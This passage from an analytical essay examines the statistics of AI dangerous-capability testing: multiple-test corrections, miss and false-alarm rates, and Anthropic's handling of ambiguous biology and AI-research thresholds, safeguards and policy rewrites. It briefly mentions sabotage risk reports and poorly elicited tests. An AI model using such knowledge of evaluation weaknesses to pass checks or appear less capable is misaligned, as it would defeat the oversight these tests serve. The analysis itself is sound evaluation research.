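Vaccaro and colleagues also recognize that large human studies can't keep up with new models. They suggest fitting a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, and reserving human trials for spot checks and for models with worryingly high predicted uplift. This is hard to do well at present because there are few uplift trials to fit the regression to, and because in the laboratory trial, models that outperform experts on biology benchmarks gave novices little measurable help.

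### Testing many capabilities at once

The usual way to handle many comparisons is to make each test stricter. With ten outcomes and a 5% cap on the overall chance of a false alarm, the Bonferroni correction limits each test to 0.5%. Vaccaro and colleagues favor lenient corrections because strict ones can hide real risks. They recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected results.

With 76 people in each group and a 6.6% baseline, correcting for ten outcomes lowers the chance of detecting a threefold uplift from about 78% to about 43%. Hong and colleagues made no correction across their four secondary outcomes, reasoning that each concerned a separate skill. If AI had no effect on any of those skills, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be up to 19%. Among the people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture result was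 significant (p = 0.025). A tester who fears misses should follow up a result like that, but shouldn't treat it as established.

Whether misses need a correction for multiple tests depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. If a developer releases a model only when testers clear it on all ten capabilities, the cap m on each test's miss probability needs no correction. A model with one dangerous capability is released only if the testers miss that capability, which has probability at most m. A model with several is released only if the testers miss all of them, which is no more likely.

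A developer may respond to a flag by adding safeguards against that one kind of harm and releasing the model anyway. A model with ten dangerous capabilities could then be released with one unguarded if any one of the ten tests gives a miss, so each test needs the stricter 0.01% cap on its miss rate discussed with Wald's test.

False alarms accumulate under either policy. If each of ten independent tests has a 10% false-alarm rate, a safe model sets off at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Positive correlation lowers this figure, to 10% if the tests always agree. A rule that holds back a model after any alarm would thus hold back most safe models, and developers would soon look for ways around it.

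Bringing the overall false-alarm rate back to 10% requires a rate of about 1% per test. This is cheap for automated trials, adding about 17 trials to each evaluation of a safe model in the running example, or roughly $1,700 for all ten capabilities. For uplift trials designed to detect an uplift of 5, with the miss rate still at 0.1%, it raises the number of people per group from 81 to about 125. Ten such trials would need nearly 900 more participants.

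A cheaper option is to retest only after an alarm. But the second test gives a dangerous model another chance to pass, so the tester has to divide m between the two tests or carry the first result into the second.

### How Anthropic decided without a clear result

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The original version promised stricter safeguards once a model crossed certain capability levels. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a complete rewrite and admitted that these levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026).

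Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" to get more evidence, but found those results ambiguous too, largely because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

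Anthropic doesn't name the trial, but it was probably the one by Hong and colleagues. Grants from the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation funded that trial, and Anthropic staff helped design and run it. The last session was in August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026, six days before the new policy.

When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a capability level, it applied that level's safeguards as a precaution. Its ASL-3 safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from making chemical and biological weapons, and they include classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic activated them in May 2025, a month before the laboratory trial began. The trial therefore played no part in that decision, though its results could have justified removing the safeguards later.

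Anthropic handled its threshold for AI that automates AI research in a similar way. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged in its log of policy updates (2026) that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, regardless of its judgment about the threshold.

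Anthropic now uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty" for the later Mythos 5.1, and kept the biological safeguards unchanged in the public version.

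An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed, based on the public evidence, that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2. It objected that the verdict relied too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts, and raised a suspicion that poor elicitation had affected one of the automated tests.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rates the remaining danger, which also depends on safeguards and on how many people would attempt an attack. The rating was low for both known and novel weapons, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones, according to a news item carried by Webull.

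The same report showed that a precautionary decision protects people only if the safeguards work. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it corrected its February risk rating from very low to low and said other gaps of this kind were now more likely.

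### Is precaution a loss ratio in disguise?

The expected-cost rule would recommend adding safeguards, as Anthropic did, for almost anyone who thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm. Someone might consider a doubling of novices' success dangerous and have thought it as likely as not before the laboratory trial. The trial divides the odds by 2.6, which leaves a 28% probability of danger, so the rule favors safeguards if a miss is more than 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. For someone who worries only about a fivefold uplift, a miss would have to be more than 38 times as bad, which is still a modest ratio for a biological weapon.

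Anthropic's response to the cost of safeguards also fits this reading. It said it could implement ASL-3 unilaterally and at reasonable cost, but that this might not hold for higher levels, and it rewrote its commitments partly for that reason. A company whose precautions depend on their cost is weighing losses, at least roughly, though perhaps mostly its own.

False alarms also harm users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5, its public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. A student asking about cell division and a laboratory developing a vaccine could both lose access to the stronger model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), requests that trigger the safeguards go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic expected fewer harmless requests to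 end up there as testing continued. Sending a question to a weaker model is justified on weaker evidence than withholding the model from everyone, because it does much less harm and is easy to relax.

Some of that loss would occur even if the verdict were correct. If Mythos 5 is dangerous, most people who ask it about biology are still harmless, and a broad filter blocks them too. Better filters would reduce this loss without changing the verdict.

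One argument against calling this a loss ratio is that Anthropic, in explaining its decisions, gives no tolerated probability of a miss or a false alarm, and no smallest uplift that would count as dangerous. Its reasons for acting are compatible with a loss ratio of 3 or 3 million. Outsiders can infer the ratio only after a decision, and only as a lower bound, so it doesn't constrain the next decision.

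The August report does contain some of the inputs for a calculation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts a novel weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that the weapon is used or accidentally released at 5% to 20% per decade. With ten such groups, the product runs from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is the range he attributes to the report. He thinks the estimate for use or accidental release is far too low.

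The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. If the harm from wrongly clearing a model is equally uncertain, the loss ratio also spans a factor of 400. In the running example, 70 more failures by the model would be enough to clear it even at the highest ratio, and would cost about $700. Gathering that much more evidence against a doubling of novices' success would take more than six further laboratory trials, all with the same result as the first. Precaution is therefore easier to defend for laboratory trials than for automated tests, where a developer could simply run more.

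Anthropic has no stopping rule based on evidence either, but it did set a schedule. Its first policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late to improve elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. That change is sensible, but a deadline doesn't determine how much evidence is enough.

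Most seriously, the thresholds can change. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. Since 26 May 2026 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic said the change was meant to track the threat it is concerned about more closely. Two weeks later it released Fable 5 and wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced groups. On a plain reading, such a model meets the old threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version of the policy in less than five months.

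The new wording may well describe the danger better, and Anthropic kept strict biological safeguards on the public model regardless. Mowshowitz expects developers to act sensibly, changing a threshold that a harmless model has crossed and taking precautions with a dangerous model that hasn't crossed one. He still thinks the bar for changing a rule should be much higher, especially when a decision is pending. The objection is stronger for an error rate, because a cap on misses guarantees nothing if the tester can redefine "dangerous" after seeing how the model performs. The methods that allow losses to change after the results don't help, because they keep the hypothesis fixed.

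Precaution also has a drawback that the expected-cost rule leaves out. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. Instead, it found that it had only a weak case to present to outsiders because it was uncertain itself. This follows from the choice of null hypothesis. A developer that presumes danger adds safeguards when tests fail to rule danger out, but a government that presumes safety does nothing, because the same tests also failed to demonstrate danger. More safeguards at one company don't change that, but a published likelihood ratio would at least let a government apply its own loss ratio.
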